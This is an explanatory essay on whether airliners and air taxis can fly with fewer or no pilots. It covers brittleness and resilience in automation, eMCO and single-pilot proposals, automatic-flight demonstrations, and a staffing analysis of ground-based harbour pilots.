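# Why capable machines are not enough for autonomous transport: brittle automation, system redesign and the role of skilled crews

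## How a flight is run and what brittleness means

Autonomous transport moves people or goods in vehicles that find and follow their own way, without a driver, pilot or helmsman directing each step. Much of airline flying is already automated. Harris (2023) notes in *Single-pilot airline operations*, a survey of the field, that airline pilots often steer by hand only while taxiing, taking off and beginning the climb, and that the equipment often handles even the landing. European rules nevertheless require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet, and of any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Whether that requirement should change depends on what the pilots, the machines and the people on the ground each do during a flight.

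### One flight, from planning to parking

Some hours before a morning flight from Denver to Chicago, a dispatcher in the airline's operations centre plans the route, the altitude, the fuel and another airport to use if Chicago closes. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulation *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), the dispatcher and the captain are jointly responsible for planning and releasing the flight. The dispatcher must also follow the flight's progress, pass on any safety information the crew needs, and cancel or re-plan the flight if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it cannot continue safely. In the air, the captain has full authority over the aircraft and the crew.

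One pilot enters the route, the aircraft's weight and the expected winds into the flight management computer, and the other pilot checks the entries. The computer stores the route and calculates the path and speed to fly. The autopilot moves the control surfaces so that the aircraft follows the heading, altitude or path set by the crew or the flight management computer.

One air traffic controller then clears the aircraft to taxi, another clears the take-off, and others take over for the climb, cruise and descent, each keeping it apart from other traffic in one block of airspace. A tower controller in Chicago clears the landing, and a ground controller directs the aircraft to its gate, where the crew shuts it down and works through a final checklist.

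Suppose storms build over Iowa. The dispatcher suggests a route further south and checks that the aircraft has enough fuel for it. The captain can accept or reject the suggestion. If the captain accepts, one of the pilots asks the controller for the new route, and the controller may offer a different one because of other traffic. Then one pilot enters the new route, the other checks it, and the autopilot turns the aircraft. Nearly all the work is done before the turn, which takes a few seconds.

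In *Baseline Risk Assessment Framework*, a report for EASA, Roelen (2023) draws on an older NASA analysis to divide a crew's work in cruise into four functions: coordinating the flight with others, controlling the aircraft's movement, managing its path, and dealing with contingencies such as a fuel leak or an unruly passenger. In cruise, the autopilot does almost all of the moment-to-moment control, and the flight management computer does much of the path management. People still do most of the coordination and contingency management, with help from warning systems and electronic checklists.

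The ranks of captain and first officer don't determine who is flying. The captain commands throughout, but the two commonly take turns at the controls from one flight to the next. The pilot controlling the aircraft's path at a given moment is the pilot flying, and the other is the pilot monitoring. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), which is guidance for airlines, treats the pilot flying as engaged in flying even when the autopilot is on. A pilot flying who needs to do something distracting should first hand over control. One pilot assigns the role aloud, the other accepts it aloud, and they briefly go over the state of the aircraft.

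The pilot monitoring watches the flight path and the aircraft's systems, keeps track of the controllers' instructions, calls out any deviation and steps in if necessary. If the aircraft drifts too high on the approach, the pilot monitoring says so and expects the pilot flying to acknowledge and correct it. If two such challenges go unanswered, an airline's procedures may require the pilot monitoring to take control and abandon the landing, since silence can mean that the pilot flying has fallen ill without any obvious sign. The FAA's *Pilot monitoring* (2024) makes monitoring a legal duty for any pilot at the controls who is not flying.

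Small procedural details matter to this arrangement. The FAA guidance describes an airline that required an announcement to passengers as the aircraft passed 10,000 feet. This distracted one pilot just when the crew was likely to receive new altitudes and radio frequencies, and the airline dropped the requirement.

### Automation, autonomy and brittleness

Writers on aviation have never agreed on a definition of automation, a complaint that MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* traces back decades. Harris makes a workable distinction between automation and autonomy. Automation carries out predefined tasks by fixed rules once someone has started it. Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose its own actions towards a goal, within limits, without a person directing each step. An autopilot that holds 35,000 feet is automation, however well it does so. A system that detected the storms over Iowa, compared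 three ways round them and took one would be autonomous. Harris adds that an autonomous system that keeps learning may respond differently to the same input on two occasions, which matters a good deal to anyone who has to approve it.

In *Enough Fluff*, Kaliardos (2022), writing from inside the FAA, argues that the word "autonomous" is too subjective to help engineers. Machines and people divide an aircraft's work function by function, so one airliner can have a fully automatic altitude hold and entirely manual taxiing. A single label for the whole aircraft hides which functions are automated. The usual scale for cars has six levels of automation, but Kaliardos counts 24 distinct functional states behind it, even without considering how a person and a machine might share them.

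Neither word describes what happens when conditions change. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, provides useful vocabulary for this. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) describes brittleness as a rapid collapse of performance when events push a system beyond what it can handle.

A self-service till in a supermarket will do as an example. It scans tins all day without a mistake, and then somebody puts down a melon with no label and the till stops dead. That is brittleness: good performance inside the conditions a system was designed for, and abrupt failure just outside them. The designers can do something about melons. They add a menu of fruit, and a battery for power cuts, and the till is now robust, meaning that it keeps working under disturbances that somebody foresaw. (A second till helps too, unless both depend on the same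 network cable. Engineers call that a common-cause failure: one cause disables a system and its backup together.)

Then one Saturday the card-payment network fails across the town, and nobody has a plan for it. The manager puts a clerk at the door to warn people, brings out two old cash drawers, and lets regular customers take their bread and pay on Monday. This is resilience, the ability to adapt and keep working when something unforeseen happens. Woods calls it "graceful extensibility", and the shop's response includes the elements he lists: new resources, new responses, new relationships and a change of priorities.

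A surprise, in this sense, is an event missing from the designers' model of the world. Events they considered but judged unlikely are not surprises, and robustness can deal with them. A good record does not show that a system can cope with surprise. In *Dr. David D. Woods*, an interview in Increment, Woods calls reliability a record of the past that is useful only to the extent that the future resembles it.

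Resilience also has limits. If only one clerk had been on duty that Saturday, the queue would have grown too long for the manager to handle by improvising. Woods calls this saturation, and proposes measuring brittleness by comparing a system's remaining capacity to respond with what coming events will demand. Woods also argues that most systems are more brittle than the people in charge believe, because staff fill the gaps unnoticed, so someone who never saw the manager at work might think the tills were enough to run the shop. The argument rests on case studies, from hospital emergency rooms to the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, and how far it applies to airliners is an open question. The definition also allows machines to provide resilience, and one of Woods's examples is a flight-control algorithm meant to provide some of it.

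The word "resilience" can be ambiguous in official documents. Woods (2015) sorts its uses into four meanings, one of which is robustness. EASA probably means robustness when it credits new technology with improving the "resilience" of aircraft systems.

The shop also shows why specialists speak of a socio-technical system, meaning the machines, people, procedures and organisations that together do the work. The idea comes from the Tavistock Institute in London, where Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth published a study of British coal mines in 1951. New machinery had broken up small teams that used to do the whole job, and output had been disappointing. Trist and Bamforth concluded that the machinery and the social organisation of the work had to fit each other.

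### From two pilots to none

Several arrangements fall between today's cockpit and an empty one. The mildest is extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which two pilots are aboard but one is alone at the controls for long parts of the cruise while the other rests. EASA took up the idea after Airbus and Dassault approached it, according to *European Regulators Prepare for Reduced Crew Operations* (2024), published by the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a North American pilots' union. The idea is attractive for long flights, which now carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting.

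In Roelen's description of the concept, a crew could begin such a period only if the automatic flight control system was on, there was no serious fault, and the two pilots had briefed each other. They could return to normal two-pilot flying at any time, unless one of them was incapacitated. Such periods would probably not be allowed over some stretches, such as high mountains.

Pilots already do something like this on a small scale. Under European guidance, one pilot can take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake fully before taking control again. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*, expect an eMCO period to last 120 to 150 minutes. The proposal is on hold for now, and EASA has shifted its rule-making towards trying out new cockpit technology on flights with two pilots.

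Single-pilot operations (SiPO) are airline flights with only one pilot aboard from take-off to landing. Harris describes a different kind of aircraft for SiPO than for eMCO, which would adapt existing designs for long routes. A SiPO airliner would have a cockpit built for one pilot from the start and would probably fly shorter routes, some of them into small airports with little equipment. It would also rely on support from the ground. A ground pilot supports an aircraft in flight from the ground and may take control of it. A harbour pilot is a ground pilot who supports successive aircraft arriving at or leaving one airport. Harris discusses several ways of combining ground pilots with onboard machines.

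A remote pilot controls the aircraft from the ground over a data connection, and nobody aboard flies it. The connection can fail, which engineers call lost link, and the aircraft must then continue safely by itself until contact returns or it lands. It also needs detect-and-avoid equipment, because no pilot is aboard to see other aircraft and keep clear of them. So even a remotely piloted aircraft needs a fair amount of onboard automation, and perhaps some autonomy.

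At the far end, there is no pilot on board or on the ground. Machines on the aircraft fly it and choose how to respond to events, while people on the ground assign flights and perhaps supervise many aircraft at once. Someone is still answerable for each flight. In a paper for the standards body ASTM, Blanks, Cook and colleagues define the operator as the entity responsible for initiating, conducting and terminating a flight, and they argue that what this responsibility includes must be reconsidered as autonomy grows.

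### Separate approvals, and the test they share

An airline would need several approvals to move from one of these arrangements to the next. One is type certification, the regulator's approval of an aircraft design. Kaliardos describes how FAA specialists review potentially hundreds of functions one by one, along with the designers' assumptions about what the crew will do. Operating the aircraft commercially requires separate approval. Harris points out that modern airliner cockpits are already certified for one pilot to fly in an emergency, but airlines may not schedule flights that way. Pilots also need their own licences and ratings, and other rules govern the use of airspace. For eMCO alone, EASA expected to amend its rules on air operations, aircrew, controllers' licences, air traffic services and the rules of the air, and to set special conditions for the design.

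A case from business aviation shows how these permissions depend on one another. In September 2026, the FAA announced that it would stop letting one pilot fly certain Citation jets whose type certificates require two, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026). Pilots who had qualified to fly them alone under an exemption lose that permission when the exemption ends, even though neither the pilots nor the jets have changed.

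Across all these approvals, EASA wants any reduced crew to provide an equivalent level of safety, meaning that the new way of operating must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. (In certification law, the phrase also has a narrower use, for a design that departs from the letter of a requirement but compensates in another way.) Design rules also set numerical limits on dangerous failures, but this test is a comparison. Roelen's framework starts from an event, such as an engine failure in cruise, and traces the branches from it to safe or unsafe endings, first with two pilots at the controls and then with one. Each ending has a probability and a severity. EASA asks for equivalence overall, so a lone pilot might do worse than a pair in some respects if better equipment or help from the ground made up the difference. The applicant would set all this out in a safety case, which is a structured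 argument, backed by evidence, that a whole system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Three positions

People who study or work in aviation disagree about how far airlines should go towards removing pilots from the cockpit, and in what order. Some would take pilots off the aircraft as machines become able to do their work. The US aerospace industry's association, the AIA, does not go that far, but it expects autonomy to grow wherever there is a safe business case, with people keeping operational control in new roles. Others would redesign the whole system first. Harris thinks the aircraft may be easier to design than the crew's role, the ground organisation and the way an airline runs its flights. Pilots' bodies such as the European Cockpit Association want to keep skilled people on board, and regard fewer pilots on the flight deck as a threat to safety. Much of the disagreement is about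 questions that evidence can at least narrow: how automatic systems behave just outside the conditions their designers foresaw, how often pilots save a flight and how often they endanger one, and whether one pilot, helped by machines and ground staff, can do what two do now. Other such questions are whether a regulator could ever gather enough evidence to approve an aircraft that chooses its own actions, and whether a controller could work safely with one that has no pilot on board.

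## The case for taking pilots off the aircraft

Companies that want fewer pilots in the air have different aims. Wisk, a Californian developer, is building a pilotless electric air taxi that takes off and lands vertically (an eVTOL). EHang, of Guangzhou in China, already builds a pilotless eVTOL. Reliable Robotics, also Californian, is fitting existing cargo aircraft with equipment that lets a pilot fly them from the ground.

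Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault approached EASA in 2017, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, and asked only for eMCO, in which one pilot flies alone during cruise. An industry source in Reuters' *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023) described an Airbus A350 with extra automatic protection against fire and engine failure, and an autopilot that would keep working in more circumstances than today's. Reuters reported that pilots with medical conditions or too few hours could not fly alone. EASA thought limited solo flying was possible from 2027. One of its managers called fully single-pilot airliners by 2030 "absolutely not realistic", according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*. The cruise proposal is now on hold, though the union president quoted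 in ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025) recalled talk of an A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026.

Airbus now presents its automation as help for crews. Its *Computer vision automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow's cockpits* (2026) describes machines that take over repetitive tasks so that pilots can concentrate on strategy and safety. This does not commit the company to keeping two pilots at the controls. *Autonomous flight*, Airbus' overview of its projects, still lists extended minimum-crew operations and Wayfinder, a programme to develop self-piloting systems for aircraft of every size up to large airliners.

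### Human error and the idle pilot

Developers usually begin with pilots' mistakes. Wisk's *Autonomous Flight* (2022) attributes 80% of accidents in general aviation, which is roughly all civil flying outside the airlines and other scheduled services, to human error. In *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), the NASA researcher Holbrook cites a 2001 work by Wiegmann and Shappell that implicated human error in 70 to 80% of civil and military accidents. He also quotes Uber's conclusion in 2016, when it was planning air taxis, that the safest course was to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible. Elsewhere Wisk goes further, arguing that a system without pilot error is "inherently" safer.

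Wisk's 80% figure does not apply to airlines. Most general aviation flights have a single pilot, and according to the National Academies' *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), cost is the reason few of the aircraft carry the collision-avoidance equipment that airliners must have. A share of accidents also does not show what would happen without pilots. A pilotless aircraft is safer only if the errors it removes outnumber its own new failures plus the accidents that pilots now prevent.

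Acubed, an Airbus unit that worked on an air taxi called Vahana, makes a subtler argument in *Why Direct to Autonomy*. It starts from research going back to 1948 on how people's attention fades when they watch for rare events. If an air taxi flies itself with a pilot as backup, improving the machine leaves the pilot with less to do and less ready to take over when it fails. Acubed cites the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. It expects the problem to be worse in the air, where hazards are much rarer than on a road and there is even less to keep a person alert.

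The usual gradual approach to autonomy, in which a safety pilot does less each year, therefore includes a dangerous stage. Acubed would skip that stage by building an aircraft that needs no backup pilot from the start. It would at first make only short flights on known routes between controlled landing sites, with more varied routes added as experience grew. Designers would also not have to build displays and handover procedures for a pilot they meant to remove.

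Acubed's reasoning also counts against the Airbus and Dassault proposal, since a lone pilot watching an autopilot over an ocean at night is very close to the idle backup Acubed describes. Acubed cites the psychologist Raja Parasuraman's point that no designer of complex automation can foresee everything, and concludes that relying on a pilot for the rare cases is a mistake. But the rare cases will still happen to an aircraft without a pilot, and it cannot brake when in trouble, as Acubed says a car can. Flying short fixed routes reduces the number of surprises, which is a reasonable answer for a ten-minute flight across a city but a weaker one for a flight from Denver to Chicago with storms on the way.

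### From five people to two

The Aerospace Technology Institute's *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019) describes half a century of "de-crewing", in which the usual airliner crew fell from five people to two. According to Forbes BiH, the five in the 1950s were a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios let the pilots talk to controllers themselves, navigation equipment replaced the navigator, and automatic monitoring of the engines and other systems replaced the flight engineer. Flying became much safer over the same decades. In *Autonomy is the Path to Everyday Aviation*, Lovgren (2021), then Wisk's head of autonomy, argues that the safety gains that came with cockpit automation support removing the remaining pilots from the aircraft.

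Too much else changed in those decades for the history to prove that. Jet engines replaced piston engines and then became more reliable themselves. Navigation improved, and so did training, as flight simulators let crews practise emergencies that would be too dangerous to rehearse in the air. Any of these could have lowered the accident rate whether the cockpit held two people or five. To separate the effect of crew size, one would need something like the same type of aircraft, flown in the same years on similar routes, with different crews. (The same caution applies to anyone who points to general aviation's poor record as proof that one pilot is dangerous. Those aircraft differ from airliners in their equipment and their pilots' training, too.)

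The history shows that an airline can remove a crew member without making flying more dangerous if equipment takes over the work. But the three crew members removed so far were specialists, and each time two pilots remained. Going from two pilots to one would remove the pilot who monitors the one flying. Lovgren's observation about automation is also consistent with keeping both pilots and giving them better machines, which is how Airbus now describes its work.

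### When the crew cannot act

Machines do not get tired. Lovgren, who is also a private pilot, argues that even with rigorous training, it is difficult and tiring for a person to control the aircraft, talk to controllers, avoid other traffic and watch for faults all at once. Supporters of the cruise proposal say it would let the second pilot sleep properly in a rest area instead of dozing in the cockpit, AVweb reports.

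A machine could also act when the pilots cannot. In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Larnaca, Cyprus, for Athens with 121 people aboard. Engineers had left the cabin-pressure control on its manual setting after a check on the ground, and the pilots did not notice. As the aircraft climbed, the air in the cabin thinned. The pilots mistook the warning horn for a different alarm and then lost consciousness. The autopilot levelled off at the selected altitude, followed the programmed route to Athens and circled there until the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing everyone aboard.

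People made the first mistakes on Helios 522, and the autopilot did what the crew had set it to do. An aircraft that could detect that nobody was responding, descend to breathable air and land might have saved the people on board. Some small aircraft now have most of this ability. According to the aviation website Code7700, Garmin's Autoland checks the terrain and weather, chooses an airport, radios air traffic control, flies the approach and lands. In its first real emergency, it landed a Beechcraft King Air safely. According to Poliverso, the two pilots aboard were conscious but left the system in control because the situation was complex.

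So although the flight showed that Autoland could land an aircraft in a real emergency, it did not test the system with a helpless crew. Controllers also clear other traffic away from an aircraft in distress, which they could not do for every routine pilotless flight. Nor does Autoland require an airline to remove any pilots. A two-pilot airliner could carry such a system for the very rare occasion when both pilots are unconscious, but a single-pilot airliner would need it far more, because one heart attack could leave nobody in command.

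### Scarce and expensive pilots

According to Harris, pilots account for almost 7% of an airline's operating costs. Removing one of the two should therefore save about 3.5%, or somewhat less if it is the first officer, who earns less than the captain. Harris cites two published estimates close to that. ALPA's is around 4% of the total cost of a flight, and Moehle and Clauss's is 2 to 3%.

On a flight that costs $200 per passenger, a 3% saving is $6. That matters much more to an airline than to a passenger, because the industry's average profit after tax in 2017 was $7.69 per passenger, according to trade association figures quoted by Harris. Another estimate in Harris's survey, with the Boeing 737-300 as a baseline, is that a single-pilot airliner would save between $1.25 million and $4.38 million over 25 years, or $50,000 to $175,000 a year. These savings could shrink or disappear, depending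 on how many people on the ground are needed to support the lone pilot.

The cruise proposal would save money by cutting the extra pilots on long flights. Fortune's *Airlines pushing one pilot in cockpit passenger jets instead of two* (2022) reports that Airbus was working with airlines and regulators to see whether two pilots could replace three or four. Airlines would save nothing on short flights, which already have only two pilots.

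Airlines also worry about finding enough pilots. Boeing expected the world's airlines to need 612,000 new pilots between 2021 and 2040, and other forecasts that Harris cites put the US shortage at 35,000 to 40,000 by 2035, mostly at regional airlines. These numbers depend heavily on growth, which accounts for more than 60% of Boeing's total. The industry has usually treated shortages as a recruitment and training problem. Single-pilot airliners would probably come too late to help much with the US shortfall, because Harris reports that the Aerospace Technology Institute's plans had them entering service only around 2035. Every pilot on them would also have to be a captain, and pilots now gain much of the experience they need for that job as first officers.

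Removing the pilot saves proportionally far more on an air taxi than on an airliner, which spreads the cost of its crew over a hundred seats or more. Lovgren estimates that pilots can easily account for half the cost of a small chartered flight, and they also occupy a seat that a passenger could pay for. If an air taxi carries a pilot and four passengers on a $400 trip, the cost is $100 per passenger. If the pilot accounts for half of the total, the same trip without one costs $200 and carries five passengers, at $40 each. Ground staff would add back some of the cost, but a saving of that size could create a new market. Wisk also expects tens of thousands of new aircraft within a decade and considers it impossible to find and certify pilots for them all. These reasons largely explain why the companies that want no pilot at all are mostly building small aircraft.

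### What automatic flight has demonstrated

Airliners have landed themselves for decades at airports that transmit a precise radio beam along the approach. In 2018, Airbus started a project called Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing (ATTOL) to automate landings with cameras and image recognition instead, so that an aircraft could find the runway without equipment on the ground.

Its test aircraft first took off automatically on 18 December 2019, making eight take-offs in four and a half hours at Toulouse with two pilots and three engineers aboard. According to Airbus (2020), the pilots lined the aircraft up on the runway, waited for the controller's clearance, engaged the autopilot and moved the throttles to take-off power. The aircraft then kept to the centre line, accelerated and lifted its nose at the speed entered in the system. By the following June, it had also taxied and landed automatically.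 Airbus' *ATTOL Project Completion* (2020) reports more than 500 test flights, but about 450 only collected video for training and adjusting the software. Six flights tested the automatic operation itself, each with five take-offs and five landings.

Thirty successful landings show that the method can work, but they left most of what might go wrong untested. By Airbus' own account of the next stage, bad weather, late runway changes and airfields without equipment still lay ahead. That stage was a project called DragonFly, which Airbus (2023) tested on an A350-1000. It came closer to the Helios problem because Airbus simulated an incapacitated crew. The aircraft worked out a new route and landing plan that allowed for terrain, weather and restricted airspace while communicating with air traffic control, according to Airport Industry-News' *Airbus demonstrates pilot assistance technologies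 at Toulouse-Blagnac*. The pilots were healthy throughout and could have taken over. FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* describes a photograph from an automatic A350 flight, showing the pilots' hands hovering over the controls.

A third project, Optimate, began in 2023 with an A350 cockpit mounted on an electric truck. The project includes a digital assistant meant to interpret controllers' instructions, and Airbus plans to end it with an automatic flight from gate to gate. In June 2026, Airbus still described landing by computer vision as research, far from commercial certification. Dubois suggests in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that DragonFly and similar projects may not leave the research stage for some years, because regulators have given them little support.

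Automation has gone further in smaller aircraft. In September 2026, a Cessna Caravan converted by Joby Aviation crossed the United States in stages, covering 3,199 miles. New Atlas' *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed* (2026) reports that it taxied, took off, steered around thunderstorms and landed by itself, and that the safety pilot aboard never touched the controls. Choosing a way around a storm is autonomy in the full sense, which ATTOL never attempted. But a person still did the coordination that crews do now. According to Case's *'First' trans-USA autonomous flight*, a second pilot, on the ground, remained in charge of the operation, could change the flight plan and spoke to the controllers. The aircraft also flew under an experimental certificate, which required the safety pilot.

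Reliable Robotics also keeps a remote pilot in its design. Its system leaves the autopilot on from taxi to landing, which the company expects to prevent many of the accidents in which pilots lose control or fly a sound aircraft into the ground. Aerospace Testing International's *Autonomous ambitions* describes a Caravan flight that the company controlled from about 50 miles away. The company flew another Caravan at Albuquerque's commercial airport in October 2026, in a cargo demonstration backed by the FAA, according to Ryan (2026) in *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport*. These flights are evidence that a pilot can work from the ground, but they don't show that an aircraft can do without one.

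Wisk has flown without a pilot aboard since 2017 and had made more than 1,600 test flights with five generations of aircraft by the time its policy manager spoke to the trade body NBAA. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wisk expands autonomous eVTOL testing with second Generation 6 aircraft* reports that the sixth generation, which Wisk hopes to certify, has done hover and low-speed tests but has not yet made the difficult change from hovering to flying on the wing. Wisk describes its software as deterministic and based on procedures, so much of what it calls autonomy is closer to thorough automation. In Wisk's *How Autonomous Flight Works*, a supervisor on the ground still starts each flight, monitors several aircraft and deals with air traffic controllers. If the link to the ground fails, the aircraft lands by itself.

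Only EHang has carried passengers in large numbers with no pilot aboard. An executive cited in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026) counts more than 5,000 such flights in Hefei. Chinese regulators have certified both the aircraft and an airline to operate it, but commercial service has not begun. EHang's second-quarter results (EHang, 2026) describe 17 months of safe trial operations, more cautious regulators, and a first test route between two separate points that had only just entered internal trials. At EHang's public flights in Hong Kong that August, the aircraft flew low along pre-programmed routes (EHang, 2026).

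Five thousand flights without an accident is an achievement for a new kind of aircraft, but it is few by airline standards. That record rules out, with 95% confidence, only an accident rate worse than about one in 1,700 flights. According to the Boeing figures that Holbrook uses, the world's airliners had 388 accidents in 244 million departures between 2007 and 2016, or about one in 630,000.

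## The case for redesigning the whole transport system first

Airbus, Joby and EHang tested aircraft one flight at a time, but an airline also has to prepare, load, crew and dispatch hundreds of flights a day. Don Harris, who studies human factors at Coventry University, thinks single-pilot airliners could fail here. His 2023 survey is subtitled "Designing the aircraft may be the easy part". He has been writing about how to design such an aircraft since 2007, and he thinks engineers and regulators may well solve the technical and safety problems. The Aerospace Technology Institute, which supported the survey and wants single-pilot airliners built, also says that building the aircraft is only half the challenge and operating it in an airline is the other half.

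Harris borrows Boeing's checklist for new aerospace products, which must make economic sense, work technically, satisfy regulators and be acceptable to the public. For the single-pilot airliner, he adds a fifth requirement, that an airline can organise itself to use it.

### Five requirements and two routes

Harris sets out what a single-pilot airliner would have to achieve:

- It must fly in all the airspace that airliners use, and in the same weather, without special treatment from air traffic control.
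- Professional pilots with an airline licence must be able to fly it after some specific training, but nothing extraordinary.
- It must work at crowded international hubs and also at remote airfields with few controllers and only basic landing aids.
- Its total cost, including purchase, training, maintenance and support from the ground, must be lower than that of a two-pilot airliner.
- It must be at least as safe as a modern airliner in all respects.

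The safety requirement is stricter than EASA's, which asks only for equivalence overall. The requirements also conflict. A person on the ground who follows every flight may make it safer, but their salary adds to costs. A specialist at each airport could help greatly at a busy hub, but a remote airfield with three flights a day is unlikely to have one.

One way to meet the requirements is to put more automation and autonomy on the aircraft. In the 1990s, engineers built "cockpit assistants", programs that compared the pilot's inputs with what the aircraft's state required and flagged any difference. Their success was limited, largely by the computers of the time. Harris expects a modern version to have adjustable authority. On a quiet flight, it might only suggest a better altitude. If sensors showed that the pilot was overloaded, it could take over a set of tasks the pilot had agreed to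 in advance. If the pilot had collapsed and a collision was imminent, it could steer the aircraft to avoid it without the pilot's input.

The other approach is to move the second pilot to the ground, using technology from drones and single-seat military aircraft. NASA and two British research programmes have pursued it. Onboard machines would still do much of the cross-checking and monitoring, but people on the ground would help the captain make decisions. Harris treats the two approaches as ends of a continuum, because even a highly autonomous single-pilot aircraft would need some support from the ground.

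Either route changes the captain's job. The captain would set goals for the flight, judge whether the machine was pursuing them sensibly, and decide what to do when something unusual happened. Harris cites a proposal to change the job title from "pilot" to "mission manager".

### Help from the ground

Researchers have proposed several versions of the ground pilot. To see how they differ, suppose a lone captain is flying from a busy airport to a small one and a hydraulic pump fails halfway.

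In the remote-pilot design, the captain normally flies alone, but one ground pilot is available from before departure until the engines stop and can take control if necessary. When the pump fails, the captain calls the ground pilot, who can read out the checklist or fly the aircraft while the captain deals with the fault.

A harbour pilot knows the airspace and procedures around one airport well. The captain in this example would have had one harbour pilot's help after take-off and would expect another's before landing, but the pump failed in between. The researchers Schmid and Korn therefore proposed a three-part version, with separate ground staff for departure, cruise and arrival.

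A hybrid operator dispatches and supports several aircraft at once. If a pump fails on one of them, the operator passes the other flights to colleagues and gives that aircraft full attention.

The specialist design splits that job between two kinds of people. "Super dispatchers" look after flights without problems, and ground pilots stand by for flights that develop them. A ground pilot can also call on the airline's engineers and route planners, an arrangement Harris calls the Apollo 13 scenario.

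(A NASA meeting also considered training a member of the cabin crew as an emergency pilot, but researchers did not pursue it.)

The hybrid and specialist designs look efficient because they reserve full attention for flights in trouble, but a ground pilot who joins after the pump has failed must catch up on the fuel, the weather and whatever the captain has already tried. These designs also work best when problems occur one at a time. If storms stop landings in Chicago, thirty captains may want a new plan within the same ten minutes, and the operations centre could be saturated in Woods's sense, with no spare capacity left when every flight needs some.

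### Counting the staff

Giving every flight its own remote pilot would save an airline very little, since it would in effect move each first officer to a desk. Sharing remote pilots between flights has limited benefit because captains need the most support while taxiing out, taking off, approaching and landing, and the airline must have enough remote pilots for the busiest moment of the day. Suppose 40 of its aircraft leave between 6:00 and 6:30 in the morning, and each needs a remote pilot's full attention for half an hour. Just before 6:30 the airline needs nearly 40 remote pilots, even if the rest of the morning is quiet, and a few more in reserve for emergencies.

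Harbour pilots should do better, because they help only with departure and arrival and then move on to the next aircraft. One study that Harris cites suggested that a harbour pilot could handle four to six approaches in a row if nothing went wrong. *Estimating the required number of Harbour Pilots to support airline operations* (Harris, 2022) gives a firmer number, based on a simulation of a low-cost airline's day at a British regional airport. Harris modelled each departure and arrival as a timeline of tasks and ran the simulation repeatedly with different staffing. The airline needed six harbour pilots per shift, provided each could handle both departures and arrivals.

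There are three shifts, so this comes to 18 harbour-pilot duties a day. They cover 132 movements (take-offs or landings), and therefore 132 flights that begin or end at this airport. If a first officer flies four flights a day (an assumption for this comparison, not part of Harris's model), the same flights need 33 first-officer duties, so replacing first officers with harbour pilots appears to save 15 duties a day.

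But the captain also needs a harbour pilot at the other end of each flight. If the other airports could use their harbour pilots just as efficiently, they would need another 18 duties between them.

| Daily duties for 132 flights | Captains | First officers | Harbour pilots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pilots aboard | 33 | 33 | 0 | 66 |
| One pilot, harbour pilots at this airport only | 33 | 0 | 18 | 51 |
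| One pilot, harbour pilots at both ends | 33 | 0 | 36 | 69 |

The saving has disappeared because a first officer who flies four flights a day helps with eight take-offs and landings, while a harbour pilot in Harris's model helps with just over seven.

The saving depends heavily on flight length. If first officers fly only two longer flights a day, the 132 flights require 66 first-officer duties, and replacing those with 36 harbour-pilot duties would save a lot. If they fly six short hops a day, the flights require only 22 first-officer duties, and the harbour pilots would cost more. Single-pilot airliners would probably fly the shorter routes, where harbour pilots compare least favourably with first officers.

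The estimate of 18 duties for the other airports is also optimistic. This airline has 132 movements a day at the simulated airport, but it might have only four at a small destination, where a harbour pilot would spend most of the day waiting. Harris concludes that needing harbour pilots at both ends of a route would severely limit where a single-pilot airliner could go. This weakens the case for such an airliner, because little-used routes with small aircraft are among the best reasons for having one. On a 19-seat aircraft, the pay of two pilots has to be spread over 19 tickets.

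Harris proposes that airports employ the harbour pilots and share them among airlines, as seaports do. Each pilot would then have to support several types of aircraft, and perhaps take control of them, and it is not clear that one person could do this. Since harbour pilots work over a data link, one person in a central office could instead cover several quiet airports. That would recover some of the saving but dilute the local knowledge that is the reason for having harbour pilots.

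Pay and working hours also affect the calculation. A maritime pilot at a major port has usually qualified as a ship's master and served as a captain or chief officer. Harris expects airline harbour pilots to need similar knowledge and qualifications, so they could easily earn more than the first officers they replace. If flying alone proves more tiring, regulators may also shorten the captain's working day. A limit of three flights instead of four would raise the captains' duties in the table from 33 to 44. But the airline would no longer have to pair each captain with a suitable first officer, which would simplify its rosters and let it employ fewer pilots overall.

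These results come from a simulation of one airline with one type of aircraft at one airport, and modelling a whole network could change the totals considerably. Even so, an airline that counted only the cockpit salaries it saved would certainly get the total wrong.

### Work that somebody else must do

Before a flight, the two pilots review the weather, the flight plan, the fuel and official notices about matters such as closed runways. Harris estimates that this takes up to an hour when they share the work. One of them then walks round the outside of the aircraft to check its condition. A lone captain could do all of this, which would take much longer, or hand some of it to others. Harris suggests that an engineer could do the external check and a dispatcher could verify the load sheet, which records the aircraft's weight and balance.

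The captain must still sign to accept the aircraft. Captains already rely on a first officer's external check, but the first officer is a trained pilot who is about to fly in the same aircraft. Under the new arrangement, the captain would be legally answerable for checks by people who stay on the ground and may work for another company. Airlines and regulators would have to decide what that signature means.

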